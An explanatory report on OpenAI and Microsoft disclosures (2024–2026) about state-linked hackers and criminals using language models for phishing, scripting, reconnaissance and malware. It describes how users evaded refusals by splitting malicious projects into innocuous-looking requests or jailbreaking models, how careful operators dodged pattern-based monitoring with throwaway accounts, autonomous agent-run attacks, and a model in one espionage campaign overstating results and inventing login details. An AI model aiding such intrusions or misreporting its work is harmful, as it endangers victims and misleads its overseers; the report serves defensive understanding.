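# OpenAI and Microsoft on state hackers' use of language models and on AI for cyber defense

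## What did OpenAI and Microsoft report in February 2024?

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that produces text and code in response to written requests. The best known are the models behind ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. On 14 February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, announced that they had cut off five hacking groups tied to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea that had been using OpenAI's models. The groups had used the models much as programmers and office workers do, and the companies had not seen any new kind of attack result. OpenAI published a short account, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), and Microsoft published a longer post, *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI*, which contains most of the detail.

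A threat actor is a person or group that carries out cyberattacks or deceptive campaigns. It is state-affiliated if it has ties to a government. In its naming guide, Microsoft counts a group as a nation-state actor if it acts on behalf of a state program or is directed by one, whether it seeks secrets, money or revenge. Security firms use their own names for these groups, so one Russian group is called APT28, Fancy Bear, Sofacy and Forest Blizzard.

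"Forest Blizzard" follows the weather-themed naming scheme that Microsoft (2023) adopted in April of that year to replace one based on elements, trees and volcanoes. The second word marks the country: Blizzard for Russia, Typhoon for China, Sandstorm for Iran and Sleet for North Korea. The first word distinguishes groups from the same country. Microsoft labels activity it cannot yet place "Storm" plus a four-digit number, and assigns a full name once analysts know enough about the group's equipment, tools, victims and motives. All five groups in the February 2024 report had full names, so Microsoft was already confident of who they were before the question of LLMs came up.

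### How the companies found the accounts

To find hackers who were using chatbots, Microsoft and OpenAI started with who was asking the questions. Hackers are hard to catch by what they ask, because most of it is ordinary. A question about radar imaging, for example, could come from a student.

Microsoft's threat intelligence unit was tracking more than 300 groups at the time, 160 of them nation-state actors. It records the online identities and infrastructure (such as servers, internet addresses and domain names) that each group uses. The unit shared with OpenAI the activity it had collected from infrastructure already tied to known groups. OpenAI then looked for abuse of its own platform, investigated the accounts it identified and terminated them. OpenAI wrote that its investigators' methods include using its own models to pursue leads, studying how adversaries interact with the platform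 and assessing their broader intentions.

The advantage of this order of work is that the attribution does not depend on the content of the chats. Once OpenAI knew that an account belonged to Russian military intelligence, even a routine question about satellites was worth reading. But the method can only find groups that Microsoft already knows, working from places that Microsoft already watches.

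Outsiders can't check which accounts belonged to which group, because neither company published the signals it used to link them. Satter reported for Reuters, in *Microsoft says it caught hackers from China, Russia and Iran using its AI tools*, that neither Tom Burt, Microsoft's vice president for customer security, nor Bob Rotsted, who led threat intelligence at OpenAI, would discuss the volume of activity or the number of accounts suspended. The five groups could therefore have used five accounts or hundreds.

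The security writer Schneier (2024) argued in *Microsoft Is Spying on Users of Its AI Tools* that the companies could only have learned what they disclosed by spying on chatbot sessions. Readers replied under his post that the companies might have identified the groups by other means, such as where their connections came from, and looked at the sessions only afterwards. Microsoft described something close to this. That would mean less monitoring than Schneier alleged, but the companies would still have had to inspect some of what the groups typed to report what they asked for. *How Online Privacy Is Like Fishing*, a follow-up essay on Schneier on Security, answers those who thought "spying" an unfair word for something that every cloud provider does. It argues that people expect such monitoring only because each generation takes the level of privacy it started out with as normal.

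### The five groups

Forest Blizzard is part of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and Microsoft links it to Unit 26165. It targets governments, defense and energy companies, transport and logistics firms, IT companies and non-governmental organizations, and it had been extremely active against organizations connected with the war in Ukraine. It asked the models mainly about satellite communication protocols and radar imaging. Microsoft thought these questions might relate to conventional military operations in Ukraine, in which case they had little to do with hacking. The group also wanted help with basic scripts, which are short programs that automate tasks such as sorting files or picking out data.

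Emerald Sleet, a North Korean group that other firms call Kimsuky, relies on spear-phishing, which uses deceptive messages written for a particular person to steal passwords or plant malware. It poses as universities and non-governmental organizations to get experts on North Korea to reply with their views on foreign policy. The group asked the models which think tanks, government bodies and experts dealt with defense or with North Korea's nuclear weapons, and it used the models to draft text that Microsoft judged likely to be for spear-phishing. It also asked about publicly known software flaws, including "Follina", a flaw in a Microsoft support tool, and wanted help with simple scripts and web technologies.

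The requests that look most like preparation for an attack came from Crimson Sandstorm, which Microsoft connects to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The group has targeted defense, shipping, transport, healthcare and technology organizations since at least 2017. It usually delivers malware by tricking victims or through "watering hole" attacks, which plant malware on websites the targets are likely to visit. The group asked the models to write phishing emails, including one that posed as an international development agency and one meant to lure prominent feminists to a website about feminism that the attackers had built. It also asked for code for apps, for websites and for sending information out of a system by email, which fits earlier research that found Crimson Sandstorm malware receiving commands by email. Microsoft says the group was also "attempting" to get code to evade detection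 and ways to switch off antivirus software. Neither company disclosed how the models responded.

The remaining two groups are Chinese, and Microsoft did not name an agency behind either. Charcoal Typhoon targets governments, universities, communications infrastructure, oil and gas companies and IT firms, mostly in Taiwan, Thailand, Mongolia, Malaysia, France and Nepal. It is also interested in people anywhere who oppose China's policies. It used the models to research companies and security tools, write and debug scripts, translate, and draft messages that could deceive targets. Some of its requests concerned advanced commands and deeper access to a system, which an intruder needs after getting in. Microsoft called this activity a "limited exploration".

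Salmon Typhoon has targeted American defense contractors, government agencies and makers of cryptographic technology for more than a decade, with long quiet periods. Throughout 2023 it asked the models about intelligence agencies, notable individuals, regional politics, American influence and other hacking groups, which Microsoft compared to using a search engine. The group also used the models to translate technical papers, look for errors in its code and learn about common ways to hide running processes on a computer.

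The only refusal mentioned in either account involved Salmon Typhoon. Microsoft observed the group asking for help developing code with potentially malicious intent, and noted that the model declined. The safeguards therefore worked at least once, but a refusal rate can't be estimated because it is unknown how often the models refused the other four groups.

### Microsoft's technique labels

Microsoft sorted what it saw into categories such as "LLM-informed reconnaissance" (reconnaissance is gathering information about targets and technologies before an attack). It hoped other defenders would adopt the labels as a common vocabulary. It listed nine of them in an appendix. The table shows which labels apply to each of the five groups, and includes every label that appears in a group's profile or in the appendix.

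| Technique label | Forest Blizzard | Emerald Sleet | Crimson Sandstorm | Charcoal Typhoon | Salmon Typhoon | In the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-enhanced scripting techniques | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| LLM-informed reconnaissance | yes | yes | – | yes | yes | yes |
| LLM-supported social engineering | – | yes | yes | yes | – | yes |
| LLM-refined operational command techniques | – | – | – | yes | yes | no |
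| LLM-assisted vulnerability research | – | yes | – | – | – | yes |
| LLM-enhanced anomaly detection evasion | – | – | yes | – | – | yes |
| LLM-aided technical translation and explanation | – | – | – | – | yes | no |
| LLM-aided development | – | – | – | – | – | yes |
| LLM-optimized payload crafting | – | – | – | – | – | yes |
| LLM-directed security feature bypass | – | – | – | – | – | yes |
| LLM-advised resource development | – | – | – | – | – | yes |

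OpenAI and Microsoft reported that all five groups used language models for help with scripts, and that all except Crimson Sandstorm used them for reconnaissance. Three groups used them for social engineering, which means tricking people.

Microsoft did not attribute four of the nine labels in the appendix to any of the five groups. These include some of the most alarming ones: developing tools such as malware, crafting payloads (the part of an attack that carries out the harmful action on the victim's machine) and getting around protections such as two-factor authentication. The appendix lists them because Microsoft based it on its cases "as well as other potential misuse of AI", so not all nine are observed behaviors. Microsoft also called the five profiles a sample of what it had observed, so a label's absence from them does not prove that no hacker had tried the technique. Two labels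 in the profiles, for operational commands and technical translation, are missing from the appendix, and Microsoft did not explain why.

A "yes" in the table gives little indication of how serious a request was. For example, the scripting label covers both Forest Blizzard's file handling and Crimson Sandstorm's code for emailing information out of a system. The choice of label is also a matter of judgment. Microsoft put Crimson Sandstorm's questions about disabling antivirus software under evasion, but they would have fit equally well under bypassing security features.

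Microsoft also wrote that it was working with MITRE, an American nonprofit, to add these techniques to ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalog of attackers' methods. In March 2026, MITRE created an entry of this kind under a different name, *Query Public AI Services* (2026). The entry lists Kimsuky's search for think tanks and experts as one of its examples and classes the technique as one that defenders cannot easily prevent.

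### What the companies concluded

Microsoft wrote that neither company had yet observed "particularly novel or unique" attack or abuse techniques resulting from these groups' use of AI. It also wrote that the research had found no significant attacks employing "the LLMs we monitor closely", which covers the companies' own systems but not other models that hackers may have used. OpenAI concluded that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious cyber tasks beyond what people could already do with public tools that don't use AI.

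OpenAI based its conclusion on earlier tests as well as the five cases. It said the groups' activity was consistent with what outside security experts had found when they tested GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. OpenAI published the test results in the *GPT-4 System Card* when it released the model in March 2023.

The experts tested GPT-4 on software flaws and social engineering. It could explain some flaws if the source code fit in its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. It did poorly at building exploits, code that uses a flaw to break into a system. In social engineering, it struggled to list targets and to work recent information into a message, but it wrote realistic messages when the tester supplied background on the target. One expert used it to draft emails aimed at a company's employees. Overall, OpenAI judged that GPT-4 was no better than existing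 tools for reconnaissance, exploiting flaws or navigating a network, and was worse than them at discovering new flaws.

The five cases fit this picture fairly well. The groups mostly wanted explanations, drafts and simple code, which GPT-4 could provide. Reconnaissance is the exception. It was the second most common use, even though the testers had seen no gain in it over existing tools. Hackers may find one plain answer more convenient than a page of search results. The finding on phishing is less reassuring than "limited" suggests. GPT-4 lacked knowledge of the target, but a group like Emerald Sleet, which specializes in targeting experts on North Korea, can supply that itself.

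The companies saw the hackers' requests but did not report whether any of the phishing emails were sent, whether they deceived anyone, or whether the scripts were used in an intrusion. Microsoft's profiles use words like "likely" and "appear intended" throughout. The companies had found "no significant attacks", but the models' help could still have had effects they did not detect.

These findings were about the models of 2023. The activity that Microsoft dated took place that year, and the expert tests were earlier. OpenAI attributed GPT-4's weakness to its short context window and its tendency to "hallucinate", or state falsehoods as fact, and neither is a permanent feature of LLMs. Both companies were careful to allow for change. OpenAI wrote of its "current models", and Microsoft said in an email quoted in TechTarget's *Microsoft, OpenAI warn nation-state hackers are abusing LLMs* that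 attackers' ability to speed up and scale their work with AI was "on the horizon".

### What the companies promised

Microsoft announced four principles, covering criminal syndicates and manipulation campaigns as well as state hackers. It would cut off any such group it found using its AI services, notify other AI providers when it saw a group on their systems, exchange information with others in the field, and tell the public what it had done. Burt told Satter that the ban would apply whether or not a group had broken the law or the terms of service. The ban did not cover Microsoft's search engine, Bing.

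OpenAI similarly said it would find and disrupt state-affiliated groups, share information with the industry, use what it learned to improve its safeguards, and report publicly. It admitted that it could not stop every instance of misuse. Both companies kept some discretion over disclosure, which Microsoft promised "as appropriate" and OpenAI "when warranted".

### Why publish small cases, and how people took it

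Although the groups had got little out of the models, Microsoft said it announced the activity to expose "early-stage, incremental moves" by well-known hackers and to let other defenders know how it was blocking them. OpenAI added that the habits of the most sophisticated attackers may later become widespread. There was also little public information about such misuse. As Satter pointed out, Western security officials had been warning since 2023 that hackers were abusing such tools but had given few specifics. Rotsted called the announcement one of the first of its kind from an AI company, if not the first.

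CyberScoop, a trade publication, took the report to mean that the worst fears about AI and hacking had not come true. China's embassy in Washington rejected what it called groundless smears. Others thought the threat would grow. Bajak (2024), in the Associated Press article *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use...*, quoted Edward Amoroso, a former security chief of AT&T, who expected LLMs to become one of the strongest offensive weapons of any country's military.

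The sharpest criticism in that article came from Gary McGraw, a longtime computer security specialist who co-founded the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. He asked why Microsoft did not build more secure models instead of "selling defensive tools for a problem they are helping to create". The timing supported his criticism, because Microsoft's companion report, *Navigating cyberthreats and strengthening defenses in the era of AI*, came out the same day and promotes Security Copilot, the company's AI assistant for security teams, alongside the findings about the five groups.

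McGraw objects to where Microsoft puts its effort, and that objection would hold even if everything reported about the five groups were true. It is harder to tell whether the conflict of interest also affected the findings. Microsoft sells both defenses and LLMs, so it gains when customers take a threat seriously and when they think the models are safe. The conclusion that the threat is small today but growing suits both businesses. That does not make it wrong, and the expert tests of GPT-4 also support it. But OpenAI commissioned those tests, and in February 2024 nobody outside the two companies could examine the accounts.

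## What have OpenAI's later reports found, and what can they miss?

OpenAI kept its promise to report publicly, and by October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules. These included scammers and influence operations (attempts to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them) as well as hackers. In each report with hacking cases, OpenAI concluded, much as it had in February 2024, that its models hadn't enabled the hackers to do anything they couldn't have done with tools already public. This is probably true of the accounts it caught, but OpenAI did not measure how much time the models saved, and it could not see what the same people did elsewhere.

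### Reports from October 2024 to June 2025

OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (October 2024) includes three hacking cases. In one, a suspected Chinese group known as SweetSpecter targeted OpenAI itself. In May 2024, the group emailed OpenAI employees, posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help. The attachment carried malware that could take screenshots and steal data. OpenAI's security systems blocked the emails, and an outside tip alerted the company to the campaign. Investigators then found ChatGPT accounts using the same infrastructure as the emails. The account users had asked about known software flaws, ways into the systems of a prominent car manufacturer, and topics that would interest government employees.

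The second case involved CyberAv3ngers, a group that public reporting has tied to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. It attacks the controllers that run water systems, factories and energy equipment. In November 2023 it attacked a water authority in Pennsylvania, and the following month another of its attacks disrupted water services in County Mayo, Ireland, for two days. The group asked ChatGPT for default passwords for industrial devices, the names of industrial routers commonly used in Jordan, and details of recently disclosed security flaws. The third group, Storm-0817, used the models to debug code.

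Four months later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) covered accounts potentially linked to North Korea. Some of the users behaved like Emerald Sleet, one of the five groups OpenAI had cut off a year earlier. If the match is right, the group was back within about a year of the ban. The users wanted help with tools for guessing remote-login passwords and with phishing messages for cryptocurrency investors.

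OpenAI's June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), describes ten cases, four of them of likely Chinese origin. Two of the ten concern hacking. In one, which OpenAI named "ScopeCreep", a Russian-speaking developer hid malware in a fake copy of a popular gaming tool. The developer used ChatGPT to add features to the malware and fix its errors.

The other case involved accounts that used infrastructure related to two known Chinese groups, Keyhole Panda and Vixen Panda. Their users asked for scripts to scan servers and try passwords, and for public information on American military networks and satellite communications. One user looked into automating penetration testing, a simulated attack meant to find weaknesses, by having an LLM read the results of each step and write the next step.

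Tips led OpenAI to SweetSpecter, CyberAv3ngers and the North Korean accounts, so it still depended heavily on others to tell it whom to investigate, as it had on Microsoft in February 2024. In the ScopeCreep case, however, OpenAI credited its own large-scale detection process with finding the developer. It gave no details of how the process works.

### The intrusion cases of October 2025

OpenAI's October 2025 edition, also titled *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes three hacking cases in more detail. Two show signs of a link to a government, and the third involves a criminal.

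OpenAI's best evidence of who was behind the accounts it investigated came from a cluster of Chinese-language accounts. Their activity overlapped with that of groups the security firms Volexity and Proofpoint track as UTA0388 and UNK_DROPPITCH. At least one ChatGPT account was reportedly opened with an email address that was also used to send phishing messages. The operators targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and ethnic and political groups critical of the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI judged this consistent with work for Chinese state intelligence but did not name an agency.

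These operators mostly wanted phishing emails and help with code. The emails were short and polite, written in Chinese, English and Japanese as if from academics, companies or conferences. The operators asked for changes of tone and for regional vocabulary but left in giveaways such as implausible contact details. They also asked for help with malware that can be controlled remotely, and some of their code resembled malware that Volexity and Proofpoint had documented. OpenAI considered them technically competent but unsophisticated. For example, they discussed encrypting their traffic in detail but then used a single fixed key.

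OpenAI mentions no specific refusal in this case. It concluded that the operators had sought "incremental efficiency in existing workflows" and that any advantage came from making fewer language errors, writing routine code faster and fixing failures more quickly.

The evidence on the Korean-language cluster is weaker. The cluster overlapped with spear-phishing against South Korean diplomatic missions that the security firm Trellix had reported. Its language, working hours and subjects fit what the security industry knows of North Korean hackers. OpenAI nevertheless made no attribution of its own, and noted that it blocks access from North Korea.

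Many of the Korean-language accounts were active during the same short periods, and each seemed to be used for a particular task, such as adapting browser extensions or setting up private network connections. The users worked on malware and scripts to extract passwords saved in browsers. They also drafted phishing emails in Korean, often about cryptocurrency, that looked like messages from government bodies or financial firms. OpenAI again reported no specific refusal and no evidence of novel capabilities. It also found no evidence that its models had produced the malware in the campaigns Trellix described.

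The third case involved a Russian-speaking malware developer who OpenAI thought was running several accounts. OpenAI connected the accounts to criminal groups because it saw their users posting evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for such groups. The developer wanted software to control victims' computers remotely, steal passwords and cryptocurrency, and avoid detection. The model refused direct requests for exploits and for a keylogger, a program that records what a victim types. OpenAI found no evidence that the model's other help gave the developer anything unavailable from public sources.

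The criminal made some of the most technically demanding requests in the report. Many required deep knowledge of Windows and repeated debugging, but others were simple, such as generating passwords in bulk. The Chinese-language operators, who were probably state-backed, gained most from better language and faster routine work. Three cases are too few to compare criminals with states in general, but a government connection evidently doesn't reliably predict how ambitious a user's requests will be.

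### Gray-zone requests

OpenAI uses the term "gray zone" for requests that are harmless or abusive depending on who makes them and why. Its examples are translating a text, modifying code and creating a website. Most of the hacking activity in the October 2025 report consisted of such requests.

The Russian-speaking developer's work shows the difficulty. The model refused openly malicious requests, so the developer mostly asked for components that programmers also want for ordinary reasons, such as code to handle data saved in a browser or to upload files to a chat channel. The developer then probably assembled them into malware outside ChatGPT, where OpenAI could not see it.

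This makes the record on refusals less reassuring than it seems. OpenAI wrote that its models "consistently refused outright malicious requests", but few requests from someone who can program are outright malicious. The same developer obtained working code to bypass some of Windows' built-in protections and run programs stealthily. OpenAI says such outputs aren't inherently malicious, which is a fair description of each piece of code but not of the developer's project as a whole.

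If OpenAI refused every request that could be part of an attack, it would block many programmers, including security staff who need to understand attacks. It therefore judges "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". The Russian-speaking developer's pattern included returning to the same code across conversations, which suggested a continuing project rather than an occasional experiment. Activity in the Telegram channel showed the motive.

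Judging patterns has its own weakness, because OpenAI must first collect enough behavior to see one. ScopeCreep's developer signed up with temporary email addresses, used each account for one conversation about one small improvement, and abandoned it. Each account on its own would have shown little more than a programmer with a coding problem. OpenAI connected these accounts, but it can't know how many developers have avoided detection by being more careful.

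### What the test of novel capability measures

In October 2024, OpenAI wrote that its models did not appear to have given SweetSpecter "novel capabilities or directions" that the group couldn't have obtained from multiple public sources. It made similar statements in February, June and October 2025. By this test, a model has added nothing novel if a determined person could have found the same thing elsewhere.

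This is the right comparison for one important question, whether LLMs let hackers do things that no one could do before, as many people feared. OpenAI looked at suspected Chinese, Iranian and North Korean groups and at Russian-speaking criminals over about 20 months and did not see that happen. The quality of some of the work also suggests that it didn't. One group protected its malware with a fixed key, so a chatbot's help had not made it an elite attacker.

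But hackers can do damage without new methods. CyberAv3ngers often gets in through default or weak passwords and well-documented flaws, and such attacks have disrupted water supplies. If a model gave such a group a default password from a public manual, the answer would pass OpenAI's test but still help the group break into its next target.

The test also doesn't measure speed. OpenAI thought that ScopeCreep's developer was trying to work faster and that the Chinese-language operators had cut the time they needed for routine code. It did not report how long any of these tasks had taken before, or how many more emails a group could send with a model's help. A phishing group that doubled its output without changing its methods would have gained no novel capability, even though it could reach more victims.

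Information can also be public without a particular person being able to use it. A manual explains how a programming function works in general, while ChatGPT can find the error in a developer's own code and rewrite the line. OpenAI's comparison doesn't distinguish between an expert who might have managed without this help and a weaker programmer who might have given up.

The findings also depend on the models available at the time, as they did in February 2024. OpenAI connected its October 2024 conclusion to its assessment that GPT-4o did not materially advance the ability to exploit flaws in real systems.

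### What OpenAI cannot see

OpenAI counts only the networks it detects and can't know what share of the total they are. The figure of 40 networks therefore isn't an estimate of how many hackers use ChatGPT, and it could grow because of better detection as easily as because of more abuse.

Even for the accounts it finds, OpenAI sees only the middle of an operation. It observed that threat actors mostly use its models after obtaining basics such as email accounts and before releasing finished malware or posts. OpenAI has repeatedly said that it cannot independently verify what happens off its platform. In the three cases of October 2025, it therefore could not establish whether anyone used ChatGPT's output in a successful break-in.

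OpenAI sees less of an operation when hackers use several models. At the release of the October 2025 report, Ben Nimmo, principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence and investigations team, told reporters that investigators get "just a glimpse" of how threat actors use a particular model, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). The Chinese-language operators, for instance, had asked ChatGPT what they could automate with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. They seemed to be exploring software that would read web pages, compile a list of targets and write an email to suit each one. OpenAI could not tell whether they went on to build it. If they did, OpenAI had no access to the most significant part of their AI use, and the finding of "incremental efficiency" covers only the rest.

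Hackers can avoid monitoring altogether by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Users of accounts related to Keyhole Panda and Vixen Panda had asked ChatGPT for help installing models such as DeepSeek locally. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported malware that queried an open-weight model. CERT-UA linked it to APT28, also called Forest Blizzard, whose accounts OpenAI had banned in February 2024. Nothing in OpenAI's own records would have revealed the malware's use of an LLM.

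A model's refusal to help with an influence operation may not stop it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who tried to use ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports that suggested the campaign had gone ahead without it. These status reports also mentioned the use of locally run AI models, especially Chinese ones.

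### What bans and sharing achieve

OpenAI can still make ChatGPT a risky tool for hackers. Hackers who paste their code and error messages into it show their work to a company that may be investigating them. ScopeCreep's developer revealed details of the servers controlling the malware this way. OpenAI banned the accounts and worked with the code-hosting company to take down the malicious copy of the gaming tool. It saw no evidence that the malware had spread widely.

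The North Korean case from February 2025 had a similar result. While asking for help with debugging, a user revealed web addresses that hosted malware apparently unknown to security vendors. OpenAI submitted the addresses to an online scanning service, and several vendors' products now reliably detect the files, which protects even people who have never used ChatGPT. In the October 2025 cases, OpenAI also disabled the accounts and gave technical indicators to its partners.

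These benefits are concrete and easier to confirm than the claim about novel capability, but nobody has shown how many attacks they prevented. They also depend on hackers continuing to use a monitored service, and each public report gives a careful group another reason to stop using it.

### The missing intrusion cases of 2026

The February 2026 edition covers two scams, four influence operations and one operation that OpenAI classed as "virtual targeting", but no case of hackers breaking into a network. In the virtual targeting operation, accounts likely based in China asked about American individuals and federal buildings and drafted emails that resembled attempts to trick their recipients.

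OpenAI then moved to shorter reports on one or two operations. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two clusters of accounts, one of which blamed data centers for rising electricity prices. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a supposed institute whose website carried copied academic work. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* covered one Russian and one Iranian campaign. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Iranian operators used seven invented journalists to place articles. OpenAI also banned accounts tied to scams in the Cambodian city of Poipet, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

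An intrusion case could have appeared outside this series. OpenAI's *Security* news page lists nine posts from 4 August to 30 September 2026, and none has a title about outside hackers using OpenAI's models to break into a network. One fairly close post, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, concerns people who manipulated OpenAI's models into revealing hidden reasoning, which could help others copy the models' abilities. But they did not compromise a database or break OpenAI's encryption. The list covers only two months, so OpenAI could have published an intrusion report at another time in the year.

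OpenAI's reports don't show that state hackers have stopped using its models, because OpenAI chooses which cases to publish and has described its case studies as a sample. It may have shared others only with partners or governments, or held them back to protect an investigation. Some groups may have moved to models it can't monitor. In November 2025, Anthropic, a rival American company, reported an espionage campaign that used its models, so hackers were clearly still interested in commercial AI.

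The most recent intrusion cases in the series date from October 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Its main finding, that hackers gained no novel capability, therefore does not cover those models.

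## How has Microsoft's account of attackers' AI use changed since 2024?

OpenAI sees what hackers type into its models, while Microsoft mostly sees attacks when they reach its customers' networks and inboxes. Microsoft publishes its findings every autumn in the Digital Defense Report. In 2024 it described hackers as experimenting with AI. In October 2026 it described attacks in which AI agents (LLMs that plan and carry out a task step by step with software tools) did much of the work themselves. It said such attacks were still rare, but later that month it reported a large campaign by a state-affiliated group that used AI agents.

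Each edition of Microsoft's Digital Defense Report covers a year from July to June. The *Microsoft Digital Defense Report 2025* draws on more than 100 trillion "security signals" a day from customers' devices, cloud services and sign-in systems, and on the five billion emails Microsoft screens daily (Microsoft, 2025). A year later, Microsoft (2026) put the number of signals above 165 trillion a day. These data provide more evidence about attacks than about attackers' use of AI, because security software can record that a phishing email arrived or that a script ran but often can't tell whether an LLM wrote it.

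### From experiments to a "multiplier"

The 2024 edition covers the year in which Microsoft and OpenAI cut off the five groups. In its introduction, Tom Burt wrote that criminals and states had begun to experiment with AI. In influence operations, Chinese groups favored AI-generated images and Russian groups favored audio, but Microsoft had not seen this content sway audiences.

In the 2025 edition, Microsoft wrote that states were continuing to accelerate their use of AI. It called AI a "multiplier" that hackers already used to find software flaws, write phishing messages, make malware and deepfakes, and analyze data. In the introduction, Microsoft also claimed that autonomous malware and AI-powered agents could now adapt their tactics "on the fly".

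In the same report, however, Microsoft wrote that the daily threats to organizations had largely stayed the same, with opportunists exploiting known security gaps. In its investigations, 28% of breaches began with phishing or other social engineering, 18% with unpatched web systems and 12% with exposed remote services. According to Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025), at least 52% of attacks with a known motive were for extortion or ransom, and only 4% were purely for espionage. AI may have sped up any of these attacks, but the percentages don't show how many involved it.

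In July 2025, Microsoft identified more than 200 instances of foreign adversaries using AI to create fake content online, more than twice as many as in July 2024. These figures cover influence operations, not hacking, and better detection could account for part of the rise.

### The 54% phishing figure

Microsoft also wrote in the 2025 edition that AI-automated phishing emails got 54% of recipients to click, compared with 12% for standard attempts. These figures match the results of an experiment on 101 people in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024). They did not come from the five billion emails a day. Bruce Schneier, the critic of Microsoft's monitoring, co-wrote the paper.

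The researchers recruited people at and around universities, offered them $5 and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They then randomly divided the participants into four groups of about 25.

| Group | What the participants received | Clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A spam email, toned down until email programs accepted it | 12% |
| Human experts | One expert-written email offering a research collaboration, the same for the whole group | 54% |
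| AI | A different email for each person, based on the AI tool's own online research | 54% |
| AI with human help | The same kind of email, with a person stepping in | 56% |

The human experts did exactly as well as the AI, so the gap between 54% and 12% reflects the already known advantage of targeted emails over spam. It isn't evidence that AI is more persuasive than a skilled person.

With only 25 people in a group, a result of 54% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. The gap between the AI and the spam is too wide to be due to chance, but the experiment could have missed a fairly large difference between the AI and the experts. Participants had also given their institution and field when they signed up, which made it easier for the tool to find the right person. Clicking a link is also only the first step towards giving away a password.

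The AI lowered the cost of phishing. The experts' single email suited a group of students and researchers but would not have worked on a more varied audience. The AI tool researched each person and wrote them a separate email. The information it gathered was accurate and useful in 88% of cases, and the models never refused to do this research. Heiding and colleagues estimated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the audience is large. A group like Emerald Sleet could approach many more experts on North Korea, though not necessarily with better messages.

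AI had caught up with the experts in a little over a year. In an earlier experiment, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), 30–44% of recipients clicked on emails written by GPT-4, while 69–79% clicked on emails that people wrote using a set of rules for persuasive phishing. The rates aren't directly comparable across the two studies, since even the expert emails did worse in the later one.

### "AI as tradecraft"

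In March 2026, Microsoft published *AI as tradecraft*, a blog post that distinguishes AI as an accelerator from AI as a weapon. Nearly everything Microsoft had observed was acceleration. Hackers mostly used LLMs to produce text, code or media, while people still chose the goals and targets and decided when to use the results. Even after a break-in, they used AI mainly as a research assistant, for instance to make sense of an unfamiliar network or work out which stolen files were valuable.

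The main cases were two North Korean groups that Microsoft thought were probably motivated by money. One of them, Jasper Sleet, gets IT workers hired for remote jobs under false identities. It used AI to invent names that fit a given nationality, to extract the required skills from job advertisements, and to put workers' faces into stolen identity documents. Some workers disguised their accents with voice-changing software during interviews. Once hired, they used AI to translate messages, reply to colleagues and write code they might not have managed alone.

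Many of these requests fall into OpenAI's gray zone, and none gave the workers a new capability. But help with a polite reply to a manager may let a worker with poor English keep a job, a salary and access to a company's systems.

Coral Sleet's use was more technical. The group wrote and refined malware with AI coding tools, and used AI agents to create fake company websites, set up servers and test its malware. It also obtained malicious code by "jailbreaking" a model, or manipulating it into ignoring its safeguards. This was a significant change from February 2024, when the only model response Microsoft reported was a refusal to help Salmon Typhoon with such code.

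Microsoft's evidence for AI-written malware is partly stylistic. One sample contained green check-mark emojis and chatty comments explaining what would happen next. These suggest that an LLM was involved, but they can't show how much of the work it did or how long the group would have needed without it.

More generally, Microsoft had seen early experiments with agents but no large-scale use. It said this was mostly because agents were unreliable and risky to use in a live operation. It called malware that queries an LLM while running "experimental and uneven". This is hard to reconcile with the tone of the 2025 edition, which had presented self-adapting malware as a present danger five months earlier. Both accounts could be accurate if a few such programs existed, but the earlier introduction did not suggest that they were rare.

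### From assistance to autonomy

The next edition came out on 1 October 2026. The headline claim of Microsoft's *2026 Digital Defense Report* (2026), a web summary, is that AI is "changing the physics of cybersecurity" by making attacks faster, putting advanced methods within reach of more people, and starting to automate more of the work through agents. *The CISO Cheat Sheet to Microsoft Digital Defense Report 2026* (Microsoft, 2026), a short guide for chief information security officers, divides this development into three stages.

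In the first, from September to November 2025, AI helped run a real campaign, an espionage case that Anthropic reported that November. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used its model Claude against about 30 organizations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few key decisions. Claude also overstated its results and sometimes made up login details, so the operators had to check its output. Anthropic could estimate this split because it could see how the group was using Claude, which Microsoft usually can't see from a victim's network.

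The second stage, from April to June 2026, took place in laboratories. Two models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, completed a 32-step attack without human help on an imitation company network that had no defenders. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar result with GPT-5.5 on a simulated attack that it estimated would take a person about 20 hours.

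Attacks outside the laboratory followed in July 2026, just after the period the report covers. The cloud security company Sysdig described what it considered the first documented case of "agentic ransomware", an extortion operation run from start to finish by an LLM, and named the operator JADEPUFFER. The agent got in through a known flaw in an internet-facing tool for building AI applications, moved to the victim's main database server and carried out a destructive extortion attack there.

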